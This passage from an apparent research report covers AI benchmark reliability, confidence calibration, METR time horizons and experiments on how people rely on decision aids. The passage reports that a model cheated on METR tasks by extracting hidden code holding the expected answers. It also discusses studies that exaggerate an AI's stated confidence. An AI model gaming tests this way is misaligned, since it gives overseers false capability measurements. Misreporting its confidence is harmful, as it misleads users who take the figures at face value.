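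In AA-AnalystAgent, a model has to pick the right figures out of real spreadsheets and reports, for example to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It failed at least once on the other 37.5%, though some of these errors may have been in calculation rather than in choosing figures. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, depending on how often it failed on those questions.

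Tasks that give models all the material they need test inference more directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included one in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

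### Stated confidence and declining to answer

Many language models give an answer without a probability, but a user can ask for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

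Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 guaranteed by stating 50% confidence every time. More computing effort helped only up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

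ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, isn't the best calibrated. Its tie with Claude Opus 4.6 makes this weak evidence, and the Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. A comparison with their one human volunteer is more revealing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of questions, so stating 82.7% every time would have scored 0.143. The volunteer was right on 70.5%, for which the same calculation gives 0.208, but actually scored 0.105. The person made many more errors and was much better at knowing which answers they were. Part of the gap comes from the unknowable questions, where the better models stated about 25% but guessed right far more often.

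A model can give an answer even when its confidence in that answer is low. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it does. Deciding whether to answer involves an action threshold, as deciding whether to treat a patient does. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and no answer scores 0, the model should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. But if a test only counts right answers, wrong ones lose no points, so a model gets its best score by always answering, even when it has to guess.

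Rabanser and colleagues calculated how much accuracy would rise if agents withheld their least confident answers. On GAIA, most models would have gained some accuracy. On τ-bench, this would have helped most models no more than withholding answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest gain.

The refusals that ffrench-Constant and colleagues recorded are poor evidence of whether models admit ignorance, because most refusals on the book questions were refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. AbstentionBench (2025), an earlier benchmark they cite, found that training models to reason can make them less likely to abstain.

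### Twenty steps in a row

Small differences in reliability at each step make a large difference to the chance of finishing a task with many steps. If a task has twenty steps that must all go right, and errors are independent, an agent that is 95% reliable at each step has a $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, chance of finishing it correctly. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. To finish 80% of such tasks, an agent must be 98.9% reliable at each step, or 99.8% if the tasks have a hundred steps.

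Error correction can greatly increase the share of tasks an agent finishes. If the agent repairs half its errors, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5% and it finishes 60% of the tasks. If it repairs four fifths of them, the rate per step rises to 99% and it again finishes 82%. A programmer can catch errors early by running tests after every change, but someone who relies on an outdated source may not learn of the error until much later, if at all.

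The simple calculation is also too pessimistic when errors cluster in the same tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 91%. The average is still 95%, but the agent finishes 48% of tasks instead of 36%, because many of its errors fall in tasks it would have failed anyway.

A system is less able to catch another's mistakes when both tend to make the same ones. Suppose three agents vote on every step of a task and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.3% of the time and finishes 86% of twenty-step tasks. If all three always make the same errors, they finish 36%, the same as one agent alone. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates the risk of joint failure. A second opinion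 from a different model, or from a person with other evidence, may be more useful than one from another copy of the same model.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Each model attempts more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a skilled person needs. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the model's estimated chance of success is 50% and 80%. Both refer to human working time, not to how long the model works.

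METR estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute put the model's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes in June, while Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads about 4 hours from METR's chart. Anyone who needs the model to succeed four times in five therefore has to give it tasks at most about a quarter as long as those it completes half the time.

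Whether a new model looks like progress can also depend on the choice of success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured at the time, 4 hours 49 minutes. But its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'.

If errors were independent and equally likely in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, or about 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The actual 80% horizon was much shorter, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

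METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, though many users would want a figure like that. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending a standard curve through the two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but the data do little to constrain that end of the curve.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to determine the upper limit precisely.

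Cheating also makes test results less certain. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. Successes that came from cheating would not carry over to a user whose task has no hidden answer key.

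### Real cases, payoffs and users

Test tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that mostly make them easier. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences: a computer can mark every answer, no other agents are involved, few tasks require saving a limited resource, and few have penalties for mistakes. METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

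Companies have begun to publish results from their own work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The type of task mattered as much as its length, with 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

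Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible requests. By his estimate, the benchmark trend would predict tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task. Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a gap of three to four times.

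Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

Even with better-chosen tasks, test designers would still have to decide how much each kind of error should count. One legal benchmark described by IBTimes UK gives zero on its main measure to work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. Another test of professional work gives partial credit. The strict rule suits a lawyer who will file the document unread, while partial credit may suit one who will rewrite it anyway. The two rules can rank the same systems differently, just as the ranking of Systems A and B reversed when the benefit of treatment changed.

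The lawyer's checking also affects the result. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, whose work a person can review, but unacceptable on its own. A reviewer who corrects four fifths of the errors and leaves every right answer alone raises the success rate from 90% to 98%. One who misses every error and wrongly changes one in nine right answers lowers it to 80%. A test without a reviewer gives 90% in both cases. Language models that do well alone can also do poorly once people use them.

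## Experiments that vary the reliability of advice or what users are told about it

Researchers can test how users respond to more or less reliable advice by giving them an aid, setting how often it is right, and comparing their decisions at different settings. Most of these experiments come from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. The aids are often very simple, such as an alarm that sounds when two aircraft may collide.

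### Aids that are worse than nothing

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 data points from 20 of these studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007). The benefit of an aid rose linearly with its reliability. At a reliability of about 70% the benefit was zero, and below that people did worse with the aid than without it.

An ideal user would never do worse with an aid than without it, because they would ignore one too unreliable to help, but real users don't always do so. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold for a helpful aid at around 75% reliability and note that people may keep depending on a less reliable one even when they would do better on their own.

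A simple calculation suggests why the line is straight and where it should cross zero. Suppose a person is right in a share $u$ of cases and an aid is right in a share $r$. Whenever the two disagree, the person follows the aid with a fixed probability $p$. The person is then right in a share

$$(1-p)\,u+p\,r=u+p\,(r-u)$$

of cases. The benefit, $p(r-u)$, rises in a straight line with the aid's reliability and is zero when the aid is exactly as reliable as the person. If users behave roughly like this, a crossover at 70% mostly reflects how well people in those 20 studies did alone. A novice who is right 55% of the time and follows half of all conflicting advice would gain five points from an aid that is right 65% of the time. An expert who is right 95% of the time would lose five points to an aid that is right 85% of the time. Users who can tell when the aid is likely to be wrong would do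 better than the formula predicts.

Wickens and Dixon found that reliability mattered more when people were busy, which fits the same account. They suggested that busy people rely on an aid to save effort for their other tasks. This makes $p$ larger in the formula, so a good aid helps more and a bad one does more harm. A heavy workload probably also lowers $u$, which would move the crossover below 70%.

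A bad aid can also slow people down. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 36 students to sort shapes into circles and ellipses, either alone or with an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. With only two possible answers, the 50% aid provided no information. Students gave correct answers more slowly with that aid than with none, and the 82% aid didn't make them faster. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students as not engaged with the task because they were wrong more than half the time when the 82% aid gave bad advice on difficult shapes. But students who followed the aid closely would also have made these errors, so the exclusions may make wrong advice look less harmful than it was.

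### Alarms and silence

Two aids with the same overall reliability can make different kinds of errors. One may raise many false alarms while the other misses real threats, so a user should respond to the two aids differently.

After an alarm, it's worth acting if the share of alarms that are true is above the action threshold. When the aid is silent, it's worth acting only if the share of silences that are wrong is above that threshold. The number of false alarms has no bearing on the decision during silence. For example, 60% of the patients System B flags are healthy, compared with 23% for System A, so a doctor might reasonably act less readily on System B's flags. But 98.7% of the patients System B doesn't flag are healthy, compared with 95.7% for System A, so its silence deserves more trust.

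Wickens and Colcombe tested how the mix of errors affects student pilots. The pilots steered a cursor while a traffic display warned them of aircraft that would come too close. In both experiments, the binary version of the alert was wrong in 20 of 80 cases.

| | Equal errors | Mostly false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Missed conflicts | 10 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that were true | 78% | 72% |
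| Share of silences that were right | 71% | 82% |

When there were more false alarms, the pilots were less ready to act on an alarm, but they steered better and distinguished real conflicts from harmless traffic more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers can be justified in accepting extra false alarms to avoid misses. The comparison is between two small experiments, the first with twelve pilots, and the trade-off could change if threats were rarer. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of all alarms may be false in some air traffic control systems.

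The pilots responded to both changes in a sensible direction, but people don't always judge alarms and silence separately. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students search blurred grids of digits for a 3, which stood for a threat. A red cue meant "threat" and a green one "no threat", and the students learned after every grid whether they had been right. For half of the students, red cues were right 90% of the time and green cues either 75% or 95%. For the other half, green cues were right 90% of the time and red cues either 75% or 95%.

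Students responded to red cues in much the same way whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time, as they should in theory. Their response to green cues, however, depended on how often red cues were right. Students used green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, but when red cues were right only 75% of the time, green cues had no measurable effect on them, even though green cues were right 90% of the time.

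The students had feedback on 200 cues, and the pattern was no weaker in the second hundred than in the first. This suggests that it didn't arise only from inexperience, which might sensibly lead someone to take an aid's false alarms as a sign of poor quality in general. Earlier studies had found the same asymmetry with aids that made only one kind of error. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may notice false alarms more or may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, but their experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

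### How much of the possible gain people capture

The students in that experiment would have done better by following every cue. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured this kind of shortfall more exactly. Across three experiments, 113 people judged whether an image of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. An aid that was 93% reliable gave its answer before each image appeared. The researchers told participants this figure, and a message after each answer showed whether it was correct.

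People working alone were right on about 84% of images. With the aid they were right on about 90%, still below the 93% they would have reached by always following it. An ideal combination of their judgements and the aid's would have been right on about 97%.

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's results with seven ways of combining two judgements. They used a measure called sensitivity,

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

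where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. In this task, the hit rate is the share of mostly orange images that people call orange, and the false-alarm rate is the share of mostly blue images that they call orange. Guessing gives a sensitivity of 0, and the aid's was 3. The table shows how far each strategy's predicted sensitivity was above or below what people achieved.

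| Strategy | Predicted minus actual sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Average both strengths of evidence, giving more weight to the better judge | +1.00 |
| Average both with equal weight | +0.92 |
| Require less evidence for the aid's answer and more for the other, by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either judge does | +0.46 |
| Always follow the better judge | +0.29 |
| When the two disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
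| When the two disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

People did better than if they had tossed a coin over every disagreement, but worse than if they had used any of the five best strategies. Their sensitivity was closest to that of someone who follows the aid in 93% of disagreements. They probably weren't doing this, because their answers leaned towards the aid's much less than that strategy would produce. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that people lowered their standard of evidence for the answer the aid suggested, but by too little. An account in which each person defers to the aid at a fixed rate, anywhere from never to always, fitted the data equally well. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference abstract on similar work, reports that pairs of people combine their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid do.

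In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a rating of its evidence, for example "Orange 2.14". People gained no more from the aid with ratings than without them, and a points system for right answers made little difference. The ratings could have helped a great deal. Given how Bartlett and McCarley generated them, an answer rated 0.2 had a 65% chance of being right and one rated 1 had a 95% chance, so people could have followed the aid when the rating was high and relied on their own judgment when it was low.

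One possible reason is that the researchers told participants that higher ratings meant the aid was more likely to be correct, but not how likely it was to be correct when it gave a 1 or a 2. Wickens and Colcombe also found no overall benefit from an alert with a middle level of warning. It sped up pilots' responses when steering was easy and slowed them when steering was hard, which suggests that using graded information takes attention that busy people may not have.

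### One-sided errors and unannounced decline

Both kinds of simple aid had a fixed error rate that people could learn. An AI system trained on unrepresentative data may instead give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to this. They trained one model on equal numbers of patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and another on data in which dengue was heavily over-represented. The unbalanced model's score fell from 95.0% on its training data to 73.2% on new cases, while the balanced model's fell from 82.8% to 81.9%.

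Von Felten and colleagues had 46 online participants diagnose 60 fictitious patients with each of two AI models, one balanced and one unbalanced. Participants diagnosed each patient alone, then again after seeing the model's advice. The researchers selected 30 cases with correct advice and 30 with incorrect advice for each model, so only the pattern of errors differed. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer 55% of the time with the balanced model and 12% with the unbalanced one. When participants were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the unbalanced one.

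The participants evidently noticed a problem with the unbalanced model and discounted its good advice along with its bad. This may have been reasonable, because the researchers had told them that dengue was very rare in Europe, and anyone who took this seriously had reason to doubt a tool that kept diagnosing it. The 12% therefore overstates how badly people reasoned, for the reason Guo and colleagues gave about counts of underreliance.

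The unbalanced model still influenced participants. The researchers also looked at base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The odds that a participant chose dengue over a cold fell by about a fifth after advice from the balanced model, but rose by more than half after advice from the unbalanced one. As the session went on, participants using the unbalanced model also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice. The bad advice apparently changed how they read the symptoms, so ignoring individual recommendations only partly protected them.

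Reliability can also fall after people have learned to trust an aid. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches. The aid was initially 75% or 90% reliable, and its reliability then stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without notice. Participants checked each of its answers and pressed a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable. The fitted curves give the following chances that a typical participant had pressed the button within 100 screens.

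| Actual decline | Started at 75% | Started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues emphasise that people who started with the better aid needed a larger decline before half of them reported it, 4.6 points compared with 2.5, and infer that high early reliability makes people dismiss new errors as chance. But the first row of the table shows that people who started with the weaker aid were also much more likely to report a decline when there had been none. A five-point decline raised the chance of a report by 37 points for the weaker aid and 46 for the better one, possibly because a rise in errors from 10 to 15 in a hundred is easier to notice than a rise from 25 to 30.

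Participants were also slow to notice a decline. After 20 screens, only about 14% had reported even a ten-point decline, although all of them knew that the aid might get worse and checked every answer. A doctor who learns the true diagnosis weeks later, if at all, would probably take far longer to notice. Tan and colleagues measured whether people noticed the decline but not how many bad decisions it caused.

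### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Users have less need to work out when an aid is failing if its stated confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) varied how well an AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 110 people animations of dots in four colours and asked which colour was the most common. After each answer, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could then change their own answer. They were told the correct colour at the end of each of the 100 trials.

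Li and Steyvers assigned each person to one of five simulated AIs. In the table below, a discrimination of 0.5 means that the AI's confidence did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 would mean that its confidence was always higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

The column for an ideal user comes from their formula. Let $c$ be the accuracy of a user who is equally sure of every answer, $\theta$ the AI's accuracy, and $d$ the gap between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The user should follow the AI when its confidence is above some cut-off and otherwise keep their own answer. If $\Phi(r)$ is the share of the AI's right answers below the best cut-off, the user's accuracy is

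$$\theta\,[1-\Phi(r)]+c\,\big[\theta\,\Phi(r)+(1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\big]$$

where

$$r=\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{\theta\,(1-c)}-\frac{d}{2}$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The part before the plus sign covers the cases in which the user correctly follows the AI, and the rest covers those in which the user's own answer is correct and the AI's confidence is too low to follow.

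| AI accuracy | Discrimination | User before advice | User after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 78% as the AI's confidence became more informative. An AI that was right only 55% of the time, but whose confidence nearly always showed when it was right, helped people more than three AIs that were right 66% of the time. It raised accuracy by 21 points, even though its own accuracy was far below the 70% crossover. Random guessing on this task would be right only 25% of the time. An aid that is wrong in nearly half of cases does little harm if the user can tell when it is wrong.

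People came much closer to the ideal here than in the experiments with coloured dots and unexplained ratings. They could slightly exceed the ideal in the table because real users are surer of some answers than of others. A familiar scale may have helped, but the tasks also differed in several other ways. The largest gain required a level of discrimination that few real systems reach. Improving discrimination from 0.50 to 0.76 added only two points, and an ideal user would have gained only about five.

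### Overstated confidence

An AI can also state more or less confidence in all its answers without changing how it ranks them, and people may decide better when it overstates its confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found this in online experiments at Stanford, reported in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*.

Participants answered 32 two-choice questions in one of four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm or guessing people's income from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for people alone, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

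In the first round, with 49 to 79 people per task, participants changed their response to the advice only about half the time. Those dating paintings improved from 63.7% to 75.5%, although always following the advice would have given them 90%. The researchers used these data to build a model of how people respond to advice and then searched for the statement of confidence that would help them most. If $A$ is the log-odds of the AI's original probability, the new probability is

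$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

The recommended answer never changes, but $\alpha$ stretches the AI's stated confidence in it and $\beta$ sets a minimum. With $\beta=1$, for example, the stated confidence is never below 73%. The best setting for these users made the AI strongly overconfident.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new people per task and showed some the original advice and others the exaggerated version. Exaggeration raised final accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task, according to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022). British participants gained 8.5 points on the paintings task and 1.7 on the cities task. The gain was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the American and British data ($p=0.009$).

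The gain makes sense if people give advice too little weight. Suppose an AI recommends "yes" with a true confidence of 80%. If its evidence is independent of the user's, the advice should multiply the user's odds of "yes" by four. A user who gives the advice half its proper weight, measured in log odds, multiplies them by only two. If the AI instead claims 94% confidence, or odds of about 16 to 1, the same user multiplies their odds by four, which is the correct amount.

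| User's own probability of "yes" | Weight given to advice | After an honest 80% | After an exaggerated 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full | 63% | 87% |
| 30% | Half | 46% | 63% |
| 10% | Full | 31% | 64% |
| 10% | Half | 18% | 31% |

In both half-weight rows, exaggeration moves the user to the probability they should have reached. In the case that starts at 30%, it also changes their answer from "no" to "yes", the better choice. But it misleads a user who gives the advice the weight its stated confidence deserves. Starting at 10%, such a user would answer "yes" after the exaggerated advice, although "no" is more than twice as likely to be correct.

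Exaggerating the AI's confidence therefore helps some users but harms others, and people who take the stated probabilities at face value can no longer rely on them. The benefit also depends on the advice being better than the user's own judgment. In the experiments, gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead people and say it isn't ready for practical use. In a simplified model, they show that understating confidence is sometimes better, depending on how users misjudge themselves and the AI.

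Zou argues in the Stanford article that even well-calibrated advice can't prevent errors if people ignore it. There is some evidence that people do discount honest figures. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was always 75% reliable. Participants who heard the true figure underestimated the aid's reliability, and those who heard 90% judged it more accurately.

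But exaggerating the AI's confidence may not work for long. The Stanford participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't discover that answers stated with 94% confidence were right less than 94% of the time. Regular users might notice this and discount the AI's confidence even further.

### Understated confidence

Exaggeration could also teach people bad habits that remain after they stop using the AI. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested what 300 novices learned from watching an AI classify white blood cells as cancerous or not. They judged 100 cells with feedback on the true answer, then 100 more with an AI's prediction shown after each judgement, and finally a new set without help. The researchers told participants that the AI was right about 94% of the time, which was true.

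A third of the participants saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate system. Another third saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than 80% of the cells. The rest saw only the AI's classification.

The cautious probabilities were the only display that improved people's own calibration. Their calibration error, measured as a component of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while it barely changed in the other two groups. At the start, all the groups were right about 70% of the time, but nearly half of their answers were probabilities of 10% or less, or 90% or more. The calibrated AI's probabilities were even more extreme, so they gave people no reason to be more careful. The cautious AI's confidence happened to be closer to what the novices' own skill justified.

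The novices did not learn which cells were difficult. Accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 points in all three groups, and the researchers found no clear difference between groups in how well people's probabilities separated cancerous from healthy cells. The cautious AI mainly made people less extreme in all their judgements, which can still improve decisions when the probability threshold for acting isn't 50%. For the group with the cautious AI, the figures imply a Brier score of about 0.255 before seeing the AI and 0.223 afterwards. Someone who said "50%" about every cell would have scored 0.25, so these novices' initial probabilities, taken at face value, were slightly worse than having no information.

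This result is compatible with the Stanford finding because the two experiments measured decisions at different times. Overstating the AI's confidence made people follow good advice more often while they had it, and understating it made overconfident people more careful after the advice was gone. A hospital might therefore want different displays for making diagnoses and for training new staff. The blood-cell experiment tested people in the same session, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to other tasks.

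*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* argues that its result doesn't justify secretly misreporting an AI's uncertainty. The calibrated probability should stay available, and any altered version should carry a clear label. A label might do little harm in training, since a learner can copy a cautious style while knowing that the AI could be more certain. But a label could cancel the effect when the advice is for a live decision, because a user who knows that "94%" means 80% can convert the figure back and again give it too little weight.

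## Experiments that compare people, AI and the two together

Researchers who study AI advice often start with a trained system instead of setting an aid's error rate themselves. On the same task, they then score people alone, the system alone, and people who see the system's advice. Complementarity means that people with advice do better than either people alone or the system alone.

### The average over 106 experiments

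In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three scores. The experiments gave 370 comparisons on many different scales, so the researchers converted each one to Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive $g$ in the table means people with AI did better than the baseline.

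| Baseline and type of experiment | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of the two, people better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two, AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

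AI advice clearly helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Decision tasks, where participants choose from a fixed list of options, made up about 85% of the comparisons. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, such as writing a text, so the apparent gain on those tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

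The baseline is demanding because it assumes that somebody knows in advance whether people or the AI will do better. When the two are about equally good, picking the higher score afterwards also raises the baseline through luck, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as −0.54.

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. They classified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI, which was more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust advice about it. Explanations and displays of confidence made no significant difference on average.

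The results varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 98% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular system. Over 95% of the human-AI systems used the same arrangement, in which a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance, too few to tell whether that works better.

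### Right and wrong judgements, right and wrong advice

When a question has two possible answers, a person's first judgement and the advice agree if both are right or both are wrong, and the person then has no reason to reconsider. Advice therefore matters only when exactly one of them is right. In that case, the person can err by keeping a wrong answer (underreliance) or by switching from a right answer to a wrong one (overreliance).

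Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated how often people switch to the AI's answer when it differs from their own, using ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI was right in 77% of cases and disagreed with the person in about a third. When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time.

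| First judgement | Advice | Cases | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 21 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 13 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **73** |

People alone would be correct in 69 cases, people with advice in 73 and the AI alone in 77. Most of the loss came from the 14 cases in which people rejected correct advice.

Stubbornness of this kind could partly explain why combinations do badly when the AI is stronger. Suppose people are right in a share $h$ of cases, the AI is right in a share $a$, and their errors are independent. If people respond to disagreement at the average rates above, their accuracy with advice is

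$$ha+0.8\,h(1-a)+0.34\,(1-h)\,a$$

The formula gives 63% for the hotel reviews, ten points below the AI, and 81% for the birds, marginally above people alone. The same habits produce a large loss with the reviews and a tiny gain with the birds, even though people are no better at judging advice about birds. But the real participants beat the formula by six points with the reviews and nine with the birds, so Vaccaro and colleagues may also be right about skill.

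### Following more advice and deciding worse

People do not necessarily make better decisions when they follow a good system more often, although researchers sometimes treat this increase as a success. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI that makes ten recommendations, of which seven are right. A person who follows those seven and rejects the three wrong ones makes ten right decisions. A person who also follows seven, but includes all three wrong ones, makes only four right decisions.

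Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on explanations in which the AI was 57% accurate. One group of participants saw only the AI's recommendations, and another also saw an explanation that highlighted task-relevant features. The table scales both groups' results to 1,000 decisions.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 381 | 375 |
| Wrong advice followed | 215 | 235 |
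| Wrong advice rejected | 214 | 194 |
| Right advice rejected | 190 | 196 |
| **All advice followed** | **596** | **610** |
| **Right decisions** | **595** | **569** |

For every 1,000 recommendations, people with the explanation followed 20 more wrong ones and six fewer right ones, so they followed 14 more overall but made 26 fewer right decisions. The differences are small and might not appear in a new sample, but measuring only how often people followed the advice would have missed the drop in accuracy.

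Schoeffer and colleagues also work out how much advice a person can reject and still beat the AI. If an AI is 90% accurate on questions with two answers, it makes ten errors in 100 cases. Someone who rejects more than 20 of its recommendations must reject more correct ones than wrong ones, and so does worse than the AI alone. In general, a person can beat an AI with accuracy $a$ only by following more than a share $2a-1$ of its advice. With a 98% accurate AI, the person must reject fewer than four recommendations in 100, and more than half of those rejected must be wrong. Complementarity therefore becomes harder as systems improve, even if people's skill stays the same.

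### Too little reliance or the wrong reliance

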